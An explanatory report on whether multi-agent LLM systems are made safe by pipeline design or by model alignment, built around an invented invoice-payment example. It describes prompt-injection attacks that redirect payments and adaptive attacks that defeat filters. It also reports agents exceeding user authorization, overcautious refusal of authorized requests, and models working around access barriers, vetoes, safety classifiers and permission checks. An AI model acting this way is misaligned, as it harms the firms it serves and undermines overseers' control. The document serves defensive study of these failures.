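# Pipeline design and model choice in the safety of multi-agent language model systems

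## What a multi-agent pipeline is and how it can behave unsafely

A multi-agent language model system is software in which several AI agents, each running on a large language model, divide a task and pass work to one another. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Agents can also delete files, send messages and move money, so a fault can do harm that a chatbot's wrong answer cannot do by itself. Developers can try to prevent that harm by choosing a model that behaves better, or by arranging the system so that a model's bad output has little effect. Researchers disagree about how much each approach contributes to safety and whether their effects can be separated.

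### Models, agents and pipelines

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Papers on agents call the finished model the underlying model, or often the "base model". Machine-learning researchers also use "base model" for a model before that second stage of training, but here it always means the finished model that a system calls.

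An agent is such a model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, breaks the loop into planning how to make progress, acting, and observing the outcome. To act, the agent needs tools, which are ordinary programs such as a search engine, a database or a bank's payment service. The model produces only text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the tools and feeds the results back.

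*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes the harness as two functions. One builds the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output: $c_t = \phi_H(\tau_t, \rho)$, where $\tau_t$ is the history of the task up to step $t$ and $\rho$ is whatever the agent has stored, such as notes and files. The model generates an output $y_t$ from that context. The other function turns the output into an action, $a_t = \psi_H(y_t, \tau_t, \rho)$, and here the harness can check the proposed action, change it, block it or ask a person to confirm it. A designer can therefore intervene both before and after the model without touching the model. (Some authors use "scaffold" for the parts that exist before the model runs, such as its instructions and tool definitions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction, because the harness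 keeps rebuilding those parts during the run.)

Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent when more than one agent operates in it and the agents can affect what the others do or know. Agents can do this through direct messages or through a file that one writes and another reads. Often one agent, the planner or orchestrator, divides up the task, and others, the executors, each carry out a part. The pipeline is the whole arrangement of agents, harnesses, permissions and message channels. A configuration is a particular model, or set of models, in a particular pipeline.

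Firms were still cautious about such designs in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was rare, except in coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks. Some customer-facing systems chained agents together, typically as a series of hand-offs with only one agent active at a time.

### An invoice system, step by step

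Suppose a firm pays its suppliers using a chain of this kind, with four agents that all run on the same model. A supplier emails the firm an invoice for €4,200.

1. The reader agent opens the email and writes a short record of the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the order number.
2. An employee in accounts asks the system to pay the invoices due this week. The planner has that request and the reader's records in its context, and it writes a list of steps, one payment to a step.
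3. The payment agent receives a step. Its instructions say to pay only invoices that a manager has approved, and it can look up approvals in the firm's accounts. Its model outputs a request to use the bank tool, with a payee, an account and an amount. The harness passes this to the bank, and the money leaves.
4. The reviewer compares the payment with the reader's record and reports to the employee that the two match, or that they do not.

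The firm is invented, but similar software exists. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran security tests on an open-source banking assistant. Its supervisor agent routes requests to separate agents for accounts, transactions and payments. The payment agent retrieves an invoice and reads the vendor and total from it, much as in the example above.

### Misuse, prompt injection and overreach

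Misuse is a failure in which the user asks the system for something harmful. Suppose an employee owns a shell company and asks the system to pay that company's invoice for "consultancy, second quarter". The request is worded like any other payment request. The planner writes the usual steps, the payment agent pays the invoice, and the reviewer correctly finds that the payment matches the record.

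The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies in four other countries, contains a comparable scenario. An insider makes a routine-sounding request to a software-update agent, and the agent does its proper work but also deletes security logs, because its permissions allow it. The request does not always need a disguise. In a test scenario from *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders a surveillance agent to delete the messages of an employee who has found evidence of fraud. Some responses explicitly argued for the deletion as a way to limit the firm's criminal exposure.

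When agents pass a request along, they can also leave out the part that makes it harmful. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, an assistant in a group chat obtained confidential figures from a private agent and posted them for a member who had no right to see them. The message between the two agents did not mention who was asking or that the assistant had earlier objected.

Prompt injection comes from a third party instead of the user. An agent reads some text during its work, and the system follows that text as an instruction. In the invoice system, an employee makes an honest request, but an email contains planted instructions. The reader's model follows them and writes a record with an attacker's bank account in place of the supplier's. The planner and the payment agent then do their jobs correctly using the false record, and the reviewer finds no mismatch because it compares the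 payment with that same record. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, uses nearly the same case and notes that a firm cannot count on staff to verify invoices by hand at scale.

This is difficult partly because everything reaches the model as text, so a supplier's assertion and a manager's decision can look much alike. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests a similar problem. A customer writes in a support ticket comment that the company has already approved a 20% credit. Customers cannot approve credits, so an agent summarising the ticket should report that no credit was approved.

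Overreach occurs when an agent exceeds its authority without having been attacked. Suppose an employee asks the system to clear the firm's backlog of forty overdue invoices. One has no approval, and the payment agent pays it anyway. The supplier is genuine and the amount is right, so the firm may lose no money, but it has lost control over who gets paid. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk as one of authorization rather than capability, since the agent can finish the stated task and do damage on the way. An agent can also overreach by accessing data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counts reading a user's bank activity to help budget a trip as overreach when the task never authorized that access.

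The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about a case that came to light in August 2026. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

Experiments suggest that this is not rare. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 286 tasks to four models in three harnesses, at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. In matched comparisons, the rate was higher under ordinary work pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). Only the cases under ordinary pressures are overreach in the sense used here, but the comparison matters to the invoice firm because,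 even if the firm kept out every attacker, its payment agent could still make payments it should not.

### Four design choices

The firm made four kinds of decision when it built the pipeline, and each bears on these failures.

Context control means deciding what enters, stays in or leaves each agent's context. In the example, only the reader sees the email itself. The planner sees the records and the employee's request, and the payment agent sees its current step and the record for that step.

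Role separation means assigning planning, acting, reviewing or approving to different agents or components. Although the firm has four roles, its reviewer checks a payment only after the money has been sent, so it can report a problem but not prevent it.

Permission limits restrict which actions an agent can take, and on what. Only the payment agent can use the bank tool, but the tool will pay any amount to any account. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives an example of the risk from overly broad permissions. A procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can approve payments without setting off an alert.

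Information flow is the set of routes that data and instructions take between sources, agents, memory and actions. The bank account number goes from the email to the record to the bank, and nothing along the way marks it as coming from outside the firm.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these choices in its formal definition of a "harness", which is what this report calls the whole pipeline. It defines the harness as $\mathcal{H} = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \Pi, \Phi, \Sigma)$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the agents, $\mathcal{T}$ their tools and $\mathcal{R}$ the resources they work on. $\Pi$ is the policy on which agents may use which tools and resources, $\Phi$ is the policy on what information agents may share, and $\Sigma$ is the protocol for delegating tasks, confirming actions and verifying results. None of the six parts describes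 how the model was trained, so a developer can change any of the policies and keep the same model.

### Instructed and enforced limits

The payment agent is instructed to pay only approved invoices. This is an instructed limit, which holds only if the model complies. The firm could instead build the rule into the bank tool, so that the tool looks up the approval and blocks the payment if there is none. This would be an enforced limit, because ordinary software outside the model applies it regardless of what the model outputs.

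Enforcement covers only what the software checks. The new rule would have stopped the unapproved payment from the backlog, but it would not have caught the false account number if a manager had approved the genuine supplier's invoice. To catch that, the tool would need to check the number against a list of known supplier accounts. The rule also would not have caught the shell company if a manager had approved the "consultancy".

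A limit set by instructions depends on model-level alignment, the training that makes the model itself refuse to do harm, respect authority and resist planted instructions. Developers test for this directly, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it evaluated its Claude Opus 5 model on prompt injection and malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, among other things. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's message, improved how the model handled harmful requests, even though it already had extensive safety training.

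Limits set by instructions can also be fragile. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports a benchmark in which the coding agent Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorized scope, and in 17.1% when the experimenters removed that statement. In those 17.1% of runs, the agent failed to infer the same limit from the task.

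*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) provides some matching evidence for enforced limits. It studied a pipeline with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. False material in the system's memory misled the validator, and unsafe actions followed when the pipeline had no separate authorization check between the agents and the action. The result is preliminary because the study has not yet repeated the comparison across several random seeds or extended it to more models.

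### How experiments score safety

Most experiments report an attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{test cases in which the specified harm occurs}}{\text{test cases counted}}$$

If the firm sent itself 200 test emails with planted instructions and 30 led to a payment to the wrong account, its ASR would be 15%. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt and what they count as a success. In one run of the banking assistant, the agents selected the wrong payee after reading an invoice, then stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Zhou and colleagues scored the attack as a failure because they required a completed payment. If they had required only the selection of the wrong payee, the same run would have been a success.

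An agent can avoid causing harm only because it is unable to complete the task, so a harm rate depends on which tasks are counted. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each risky coding task with a harmless twin and counts the risky task only if the same configuration completes the twin. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted.

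Even a well-defined ASR does not show what stopped the failed attacks. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) ran 90 attacks through tools and memory against a pipeline using GPT-5, and none succeeded. The cloud provider's filter blocked 54 of them, and the model handled the other 36. A firm that moved the same model to another provider might lose the filter's protection without noticing.

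Studies report benign utility, the share of harmless tasks that the system completes, alongside ASR because a payment system that never pays anyone would have an ASR of zero. *FinHarness* (2026), which adds safety monitoring to a finance agent, lowered ASR from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approval of legitimate requests fell from 41.1% to 39.3%. ASR therefore fell by 23.3 percentage points, or about 61% of its starting value, and approvals fell by 1.8 points. The loss in approvals was small, but the agent approved fewer than half of the legitimate requests even before monitoring was added. Overreach involves no attack, so studies of it report the share of runs in which the agent exceeded its limits.

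### One improvement

Suppose the invoice firm can afford only one change. It could put a better aligned model into all four agents, or keep the model and rebuild part of the pipeline, for example by moving the approval rule into the bank tool. Li and Zhao (2026) would choose the second. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, they argue that the harm comes from actions that use more authority than the user granted, and that training cannot teach a model to recognize when this happens.

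In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, as VentureBeat reported, attempts to hijack the agent succeeded 50.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% with the newer Opus 4.8. Switching on safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. Changes to a pipeline can also make it less safe. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, completed 10% of harmful browser tasks as a single agent and 31% as an orchestrator with four specialists, although the second arrangement was also slightly better at harmless tasks. These results do not settle whether a firm that can afford only one improvement should change the model or the pipeline.

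## The case for putting safety in the pipeline

Supporters of putting safety in the pipeline assume that any model will sometimes do the wrong thing, and want developers to build systems that limit the harm when it does. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agent defenses and finds this idea under several names, including privilege separation and virtualization. In each version, developers set explicit boundaries inside a system and enforce them through its structure instead of relying on instructions in a prompt. The three main arguments for this approach concern information the model lacks, attackers who can keep trying, and harm that arises between agents that each behave well.

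### Least privilege

The idea is much older than language models. In 1974 Butler Lampson described protection as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, where each cell lists what that user or program may do with that resource. A year later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. This limits the damage a program can do, whether the cause is a bug or an intruder.

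In 1988 Norm Hardy described a failure that the principle is meant to prevent, and called it the confused deputy. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission on the user's behalf.

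In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents are in the compiler's position. They traced the code of four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None of the systems gave the model a list of the user's permissions, and the researchers found no check that compared a tool call with those permissions. The systems mostly checked whether a message could reach the agent. The invoice firm's payment agent has the same weakness, because it holds the firm's right to pay anyone and uses it for whoever supplied the account number.

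### What the model cannot know

Li and Zhao make the first argument in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. It has four premises.

1. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text. Disinformation does the same damage whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to avoid it from labeled examples.
2. When an agent acts, the harm lies in a relation. Let $\text{auth}(a)$ be the authority that an action $a$ uses and $A$ the authority that the user granted. The agent oversteps when $\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from a third party.
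3. Neither $A$ nor the origin of the instruction is in the text that the model reads. "Pay €4,200 to this account" looks the same whether or not a manager approved it.
4. Training changes how a model turns input into output, so it cannot teach a distinction that the input lacks. It can only teach surface signs, such as suspicious wording.

They conclude that the check belongs outside the model, at the point where it calls a tool. Software there would compare the action with a record of the permissions the user granted, then allow it, narrow it or refer it to a person. They even suggest that developers with such a check could remove the training meant to make models resist injection.

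They reject refusal rates as a measure of agent safety for the same reason. If a user asks two agents to tidy one folder, one might use a tool that works only on that folder, while the other uses a tool with power over the whole account. A test that records only refusal and compliance would give both agents the same score, because both complied with a harmless request.

The most surprising evidence for putting safety in the pipeline is that training a model to resist attacks can make it less safe. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compared small open models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with versions trained to resist prompt injection. The original Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of 289 attacks, while versions given two different kinds of defense training refused 37.4% and 26.7%. In one case, when asked on a flimsy pretext to delete a user's account, the original model refused and a defended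 version deleted it.

I would be wrong to read those figures as typical rates.

The set of 289 attacks includes 160 that were chosen because the original model had refused them and a defended model had complied. These make up 55% of the set, and the two drops were 45 and 56 points, so this selection alone could account for nearly all of the difference. On Mistral-7B, one defense raised refusals from 12.8% to 18.0% and the other lowered them to 6.6%. Defense training can therefore make a model worse against some attacks, but the experiment does not show that it usually does.

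The evidence of damage to ordinary work is stronger, because nobody picked those tasks by their outcome. On 97 harmless tasks, models with either of the two defenses failed at the first step, before reading any outside text, 46% to 77% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the original models. However, a model with a later defense from Meta completed 85.6% of the tasks, against 86.6% for the undefended Llama-3-8B, so defense training does not necessarily cause this damage.

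A critic can also dispute the third premise by arguing that the user's authority is missing from the context only because nobody put it there, and that the harness could add it. Siu and colleagues tested this with 135 pairs of scenarios. Within each pair, the request, the document and the tool are identical, and only one fact about authority differs. For example, a memo asks the agent to send out a client's contact list, and the memo's author is a verified colleague in one version and an unverified outsider in the other. The agent should comply in the first and refuse in the second. A model passes only if it gets both right, so one that always refuses scores zero.

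With no information about authority, ten models passed 5.8% of pairs on average. The two versions in each pair looked identical to them, so these passes were only random variation. When the harness labeled each tool result with its author and listed the permissions that applied, refusals of unauthorized requests rose from 40% to 86%, and the pass rate rose to 49%. Text can evidently carry much of the missing information, and models use it. Premise 3 is therefore true of many current systems, but developers could tell models more than they do now.

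Telling the model still did not make it reliable. Four models refused 98% to 100% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 had the opposite problem, refusing just 32% of unauthorized requests. When the experimenters planted a false permission or a false author label in a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs, although six of the ten models never did.

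An external check would fix only part of this. Siu and colleagues calculated the pass rate if software blocked every unauthorized call, and it came to 63%. Software can stop a bad payment, but it cannot make a payment that the model declines to request. When models gave a reason for failing an authorized request, the most common one was that the material was sensitive. (Some of these failures came from the test's limit of five turns. Leaving those out, models completed 66.7% of authorized requests.)

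Supporters of the pipeline view reply that a model can read a limit without treating it as binding. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a document stating what an assigned "skill" allowed, then asked which tools they would use for a request. The models failed 45% to 67% of the time. They did worst when a broader tool was more convenient, for instance because it did not require them to name a folder. But the scoring counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as a failure, even if the document allowed it. Empty or unreadable answers also counted as failures, and GPT-5.4 gave them 22.8% of the time. SudoBench tests more directly whether models obey a stated limit.

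The more serious difficulty for Li and Zhao is that a check outside the model also requires $A$ as an input. If an employee tells the system to "sort out the dispute with this supplier", the bank tool can no more determine than the model whether that includes a refund. More reasoning does not resolve this either, since Zhang and colleagues found almost the same rate of overreach at low and high reasoning effort. Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks and how authority passes to sub-agents as unsolved problems. Their argument is strongest where an organization already keeps a record that software can look up, such as a manager's approval of an invoice.

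### Attackers who keep trying

The second argument starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one success. A model resists each attempt with some probability, and a failed attempt often costs the attacker very little. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that resists 99% of malicious emails ($p = 1\%$) has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of obeying at least one of $k = 100$ such emails. A model ten times better, with $p = 0.1\%$, has about a 10% chance, but an attacker can raise that back to 63% by sending a thousand emails.

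The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, which may not be true of real attempts. If 1% of emails always work and the rest never do, an attacker who sends the same email a hundred times still has a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the formula predicts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers of the second kind, adapting the attacks to each defense. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate against Meta's defense-trained model rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%, and the rates against two defenses that only reword or mark up the prompt rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The researchers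 used each defense's own benchmarks where they could, so the rates can't be used to rank the defenses. The results show that a low $p$ measured on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to the $p$ that a determined attacker will face.

These conditions were demanding because the attackers had large computing budgets and, against some defenses, could see a detector's confidence score. Someone emailing invoices to a firm could not see that score, and the firm might notice a hundred malicious emails and block the sender. Lowering $p$ has some value against such an attacker, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But some harms are irreversible, so one success is enough, and an attacker may be able to rehearse on the same commercial model before approaching the firm.

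The experiment also counts against some pipelines. Four of the 12 defenses were filters, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. A filter or reviewer agent has its own $p$, even though it is outside the model it protects. The worst-case argument therefore supports limits enforced by ordinary software, which do not depend on how persuasively an email is worded, but gives much less support to adding more agents.

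In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defenses rely on the current kind of language model. They do not prove this, but they point to image recognition, where researchers have worked on a similar weakness for over a decade without solving it. They also don't expect human confirmation to provide the missing guarantees, because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

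"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" proposes making the harm impossible instead of rare. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The paper's six design patterns achieve this to differing degrees by limiting which tasks the agent can do. At the invoice firm, a bank tool that pays only listed supplier accounts would reject an unlisted account however many times an attacker tried. But the firm could not pay a new supplier until someone added it to the list, and attackers would have a reason to target the list.

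### Harm that no single agent causes

Developers mostly train and test a model as one system answering one user. In a pipeline, one agent's output becomes another's input, and often no agent sees the whole task. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) states that "alignment of parts does not entail alignment of the whole". Each agent can pass its own safety test while the system does harm.

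Suppose the invoice firm requires a director's approval for any payment above €5,000. A supplier bills the firm €9,000 and offers to accept two instalments. The planner does not know the rule and plans two payments of €4,500. The payment agent knows the rule but sees only one payment at a time, and each is under the limit. The firm pays €9,000 without a director's approval, although neither agent did anything that looked wrong given the information it had.

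Bisconti and colleagues give other examples. Several agents can each respect their access restrictions while their combined outputs reveal protected information. In simulated markets, separately aligned agents settled on prices above the competitive level. The paper reports no experiments of its own but proposes measurements, such as the time an error takes to reach half of the agents. Its central hypothesis, that perfectly aligning every agent would not prevent such failures, is still untested.

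In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should aim for agreement across the system, meaning that agents interpret messages consistently and reach coherent decisions. Without it, two vehicles may respond differently to the same warning to slow down. They reviewed ten kinds of multi-agent application and judged that none had safeguards against adversarial behavior. They also cite a finding that adding more capable agents can make a group perform worse, although this concerns performance, not harm.

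Two experiments from the previous section provide more direct evidence. In the group-chat leak, an assistant did not pass on who was asking. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, the same model did more harm under an orchestrator than alone.

Poor alignment in the agents is a fair explanation for the group-chat leak. A careful assistant would have said who wanted the figures, and a better model might do so. Poor alignment explains the split invoice less well, because the payment agent could question the second instalment only if something in its context mentioned the first, and the pipeline's designer decides what that context contains.

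A harder objection to answer is that the composition argument applies to software checks as well. If the firm built the €5,000 rule into the bank tool, the tool would check each payment correctly and still let both halves through. To catch them, it would have to keep a running total for each invoice, and a designer would probably think of that only after looking at how the planner divides up work. A supervisor agent has a similar weakness. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisors built on the same kind of model as the agents they watch can share those agents' errors, and they recommend varied sources of oversight with separate authority. The composition argument is therefore a good reason to examine the whole system, including its models, but a weaker reason to prefer work on the pipeline to work on the model.

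## The case for putting safety in the model

Software outside the model can enforce a rule only if someone has written it and the software can look up the facts it needs. Supporters of putting safety in the model think that many harms fall outside any such rule, so the model has to recognize them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes model alignment as "the primary lever" against misaligned behavior. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticizes this approach and argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, but it describes work on model robustness as the dominant approach in the field.

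The case for putting safety in the model is that preventing some harms takes judgment, and a pipeline's only source of judgment is its models. This does not require relying on the model alone, and OpenAI also uses tools to monitor all outside use of Astra.

### Two payments that look the same

Suppose the employee with the shell company gets a busy manager to approve its €4,200 invoice for "consultancy, second quarter". In the same week a real consultancy bills the firm €4,200, and the manager approves that too. The payment agent sends the bank tool the same kind of request for both, with a payee, an account and an amount. If the shell company is on the supplier list, both payments pass every check suggested so far for the bank tool.

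Suppose a check $g$ can use only the requested action $a$ and the records $r$ that it can look up. If the relevant facts are the same in a fraudulent case and an honest one, then $g(a, r)$ is the same for both, and the check must either allow both or block both. Telling them apart requires other information and some understanding of what it means. For example, the invoice might describe no actual work, or the supplier's address might also be an employee's home address. A developer could write a rule that compares addresses, but a dishonest employee could evade it by using a relative's address.

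Li and Zhao's point about missing information applies here too. The payment agent receives only one step and one record, so even an excellent model could not notice the address. The firm would have to put the supplier's file in some agent's context before the model's judgment could help.

Models are also inconsistent at recognizing misuse, and newer ones are not always better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without production safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify. The owner of the shell company could exploit that by writing "the manager has already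 approved this". Ordinary software handles this better because it can look up the approval.

### Cases nobody listed

The coverage argument is that developers cannot list every harmful action when they write rules in advance. OpenAI writes that a well-aligned model "should just know" that some actions are inappropriate even when nothing blocks them.

OpenAI tested this with very hard hacking exercises, in which an agent has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. The testers hid a second string in the software that ran the exercise, where it was easier to reach. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks but had not built training exercises around such traps,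 which suggests that the effect of the training extended to a situation Astra had not encountered before.

Astra also tried to get around barriers less often than Sol in two other tests, which OpenAI built after Astra's training had ended. In the first, an agent doing office work met an access-denied error or a similar barrier. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the second, another model had just vetoed a command. Sol tried to get past the veto in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. In 0.3% of runs, Sol went further and exploited a gap in the review system, which the testers had configured poorly.

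That 0.3% is small, but it shows that enforced limits can depend on the model too. A limit with a gap holds for longer if the agent does not search for the gap. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A supporter of the pipeline view could fairly reply that agents should not be able to turn off their own checks, but firms make configuration mistakes.

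Coverage is still far from complete. A model that tries to get around one barrier in five can't be relied on to protect a bank account, even though the test mostly involved low stakes. OpenAI warns that a result of zero in a narrow test does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, and cites models' awareness of being tested as one reason for caution.

OpenAI also compared a change of model with a change of instructions. It measured how often agents made unauthorized transactions in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous tasks. It then repeated the test with a confirmation policy, a written instruction on when the agent must stop and ask the user.

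| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Replacing the model and adding the policy each cut unauthorized transactions by about four fifths, and doing both cut them slightly more. The policy is a limit set by instruction, and OpenAI trained Astra to follow it. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use.

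### Borrowed safety

If few attacks on a pipeline succeed, its designers may credit the pipeline when it was the model that prevented them. Hossain and colleagues studied this in their ChannelGuard experiments. They call protection that comes from a model or a cloud provider "borrowed safety", because the application benefits from it without controlling it and may lose it when the model or provider changes.

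Their pipeline had a planner that divided a question among three workers, which could use a tool and read shared memory. A final call to the model combined the workers' answers. The researchers ran it with five models on the same 30 questions and planted instructions in different places. An attack succeeded if a harmless marker phrase appeared in the final answer. A program used the log to identify which layer had stopped each failed attack.

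With no added defense, attacks through tools and memory almost always failed, but for different reasons. On GPT-5, Azure's filter stopped 54 of 90. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B had no such filter, and each withstood all 90. Qwen3-4B, another small open model, withstood 84. The division into planner and workers was not what made the attacks fail. The researchers did not run GPT-5 without the filter, so the experiment does not show how many of the 54 attacks it would have resisted by itself.

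Attacks in the user's own message succeeded 80% of the time on Qwen and 77% on Llama, but 33% of the time on GPT-5 behind Azure's filter. A team that moved from GPT-5 to Llama would see no change in its score on tool and memory attacks, but these direct attacks would succeed more than twice as often.

For supporters of the model view, these results show how much of a pipeline's safety can come from its model. Hossain and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. Since borrowed protection can disappear, they want each application to have defenses of its own that developers can inspect, test and keep. ChannelGuard is their attempt at one. It checks text at six points where information passes between the user, agents, tools and memory, and gives each text $t$ a risk score:

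$$\text{risk}(t) = \max_{s \in t,\; b \in B} \cos(e(s), e(b)).$$

Here $s$ is a sentence in the text, $b$ is one of 20 known attack phrases in the list $B$, and $e$ turns a sentence into a vector, so that the vectors of similar sentences have a cosine near 1. ChannelGuard blocks a text that scores 0.60 or more. It keeps only the first two sentences of a text that scores between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes anything lower. The same text gets the same decision whichever model runs the agents.

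ChannelGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama. On GPT-5 the rate fell from 33% to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on 30 mathematics problems did not change.

In the headline result for tool attacks, ChannelGuard blocked all 30 on each of the five models, or 150 in total, but only two of those attacks had succeeded without it, both on Qwen. Llama had already stopped all 30 on its own, so adding the checks made that system no safer against those attacks, though they would help a firm that later switched to a weaker model.

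When attackers kept the meaning of an instruction but avoided the listed phrases, they succeeded 57% to 67% of the time with ChannelGuard in place, almost as often as without it. A rival filter, which used a Claude model to read the user's message, stopped every reworded attack on Qwen and Llama, although 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. This fits the argument about meaning, since a phrase list detects text that resembles its entries, while a language model can take meaning into account. But SmoothLLM, which runs the model on randomly altered copies of the input, also cut the success rate to between 13% and 20%, so meaning is not the only explanation. The Claude filter's protection also comes from outside the model being attacked.

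All of these rates come from small samples of 30 cases per condition, and the tests used a mock tool. A model that prints a harmless phrase when told to might still refuse to send money.

### How training produces resistance

Developers use refusal training to address misuse and different training to address prompt injection. In refusal training, a developer shows the model many harmful requests with acceptable responses, then has it produce its own responses and rewards the better ones. The reward must also penalize needless refusals, or the model could score well by refusing everything. OpenAI also trains on many varied examples of its written principles applied to real situations, which it hopes will produce judgment that extends to new situations.

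Prompt injection needs a different defense, because the planted instruction may look harmless. "Use the new account number below" is fine if it comes from the firm's accountant but dangerous if it comes from a stranger's email. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, a ranking researchers call an instruction hierarchy. The system's developer usually ranks above the user, and the user above text that arrives through a tool. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, because the model must decide which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

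Wallace and colleagues proposed the first training method for this in 2024, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They generated artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction and trained GPT-3.5 to resolve them. At the invoice firm, for example, the rule "pay only approved invoices" might conflict with an email stating that this invoice needs no approval. The good response takes the amount from the email but ignores the claim about approval. After training on enough such conflicts, the model gives less weight to instructions from low-ranked sources, however they are worded. The 2026 paper extends the method to five levels and treats a breach of the top level as the most serious. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for training frontier models to resolve such conflicts.

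*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models also learn the ranking from ordinary training data. Assistants in logs of past conversations almost always follow the system prompt, so a model trained on those logs learns to follow it too.

The training does not always work. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to a lower-ranked request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three causes of such failures. A model may miss the relevant instruction, notice both instructions but rank them wrongly, or reason correctly and still produce a response that breaks the rule. More training on ranking would help most with the second cause.

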